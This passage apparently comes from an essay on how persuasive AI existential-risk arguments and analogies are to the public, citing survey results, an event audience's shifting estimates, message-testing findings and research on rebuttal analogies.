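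One of the eleven arguments was a dummy, consisting only of the claim that AI might contribute a lot to making music. Participants rated it the third most compelling. In an earlier round, AI Impacts printed counterarguments under each argument, and three times as many people lowered their estimates as raised them. These answers don't justify firm conclusions.

The argument from expert opinion did worst at raising people's estimates. This counts against the plane analogy, which appeals to the opinion of engineers. The argument gave 5% as an example of what experts believe, while the participants' own estimates had a median of 11% and an average of 24%, so a reader suggested that the experts may have sounded reassuring. If so, a story about a 10% chance of crashing could also calm some of the people it was meant to alarm.

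Longer exposure may be more persuasive. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the median estimate of the risk among 89 people who attended the Harvard event on Yudkowsky and Soares's book rose from 50% to 70%. Among those who knew little about the subject beforehand, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them. The book is full of parables, but the audience also heard a talk, a conversation and answers to questions, so it is unclear what persuaded them. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that extinction was the least effective theme in every demographic group, while risks to jobs and children were the most effective.

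Persuasion researchers have studied analogies in other debates. Whaley notes in *Perceptions of rebuttal analogy* that writers since Aristotle have considered analogy persuasive, but that little experimental evidence supports this. A speaker uses a "rebuttal analogy" to rebut an opponent's argument, as Russell does with the aliens and Andrew Ng does with Mars. *Evaluations of Rebuttal Analogy Users* (1998) describes it as both an argument and a social attack that belittles the opponent. Whaley and Wagner (2000), in *Rebuttal analogy in persuasive messages*, report earlier findings that audiences judge people who use it unfavorably. A comparison can therefore soundly answer a bad excuse and still make the person who offered the excuse less willing to listen.
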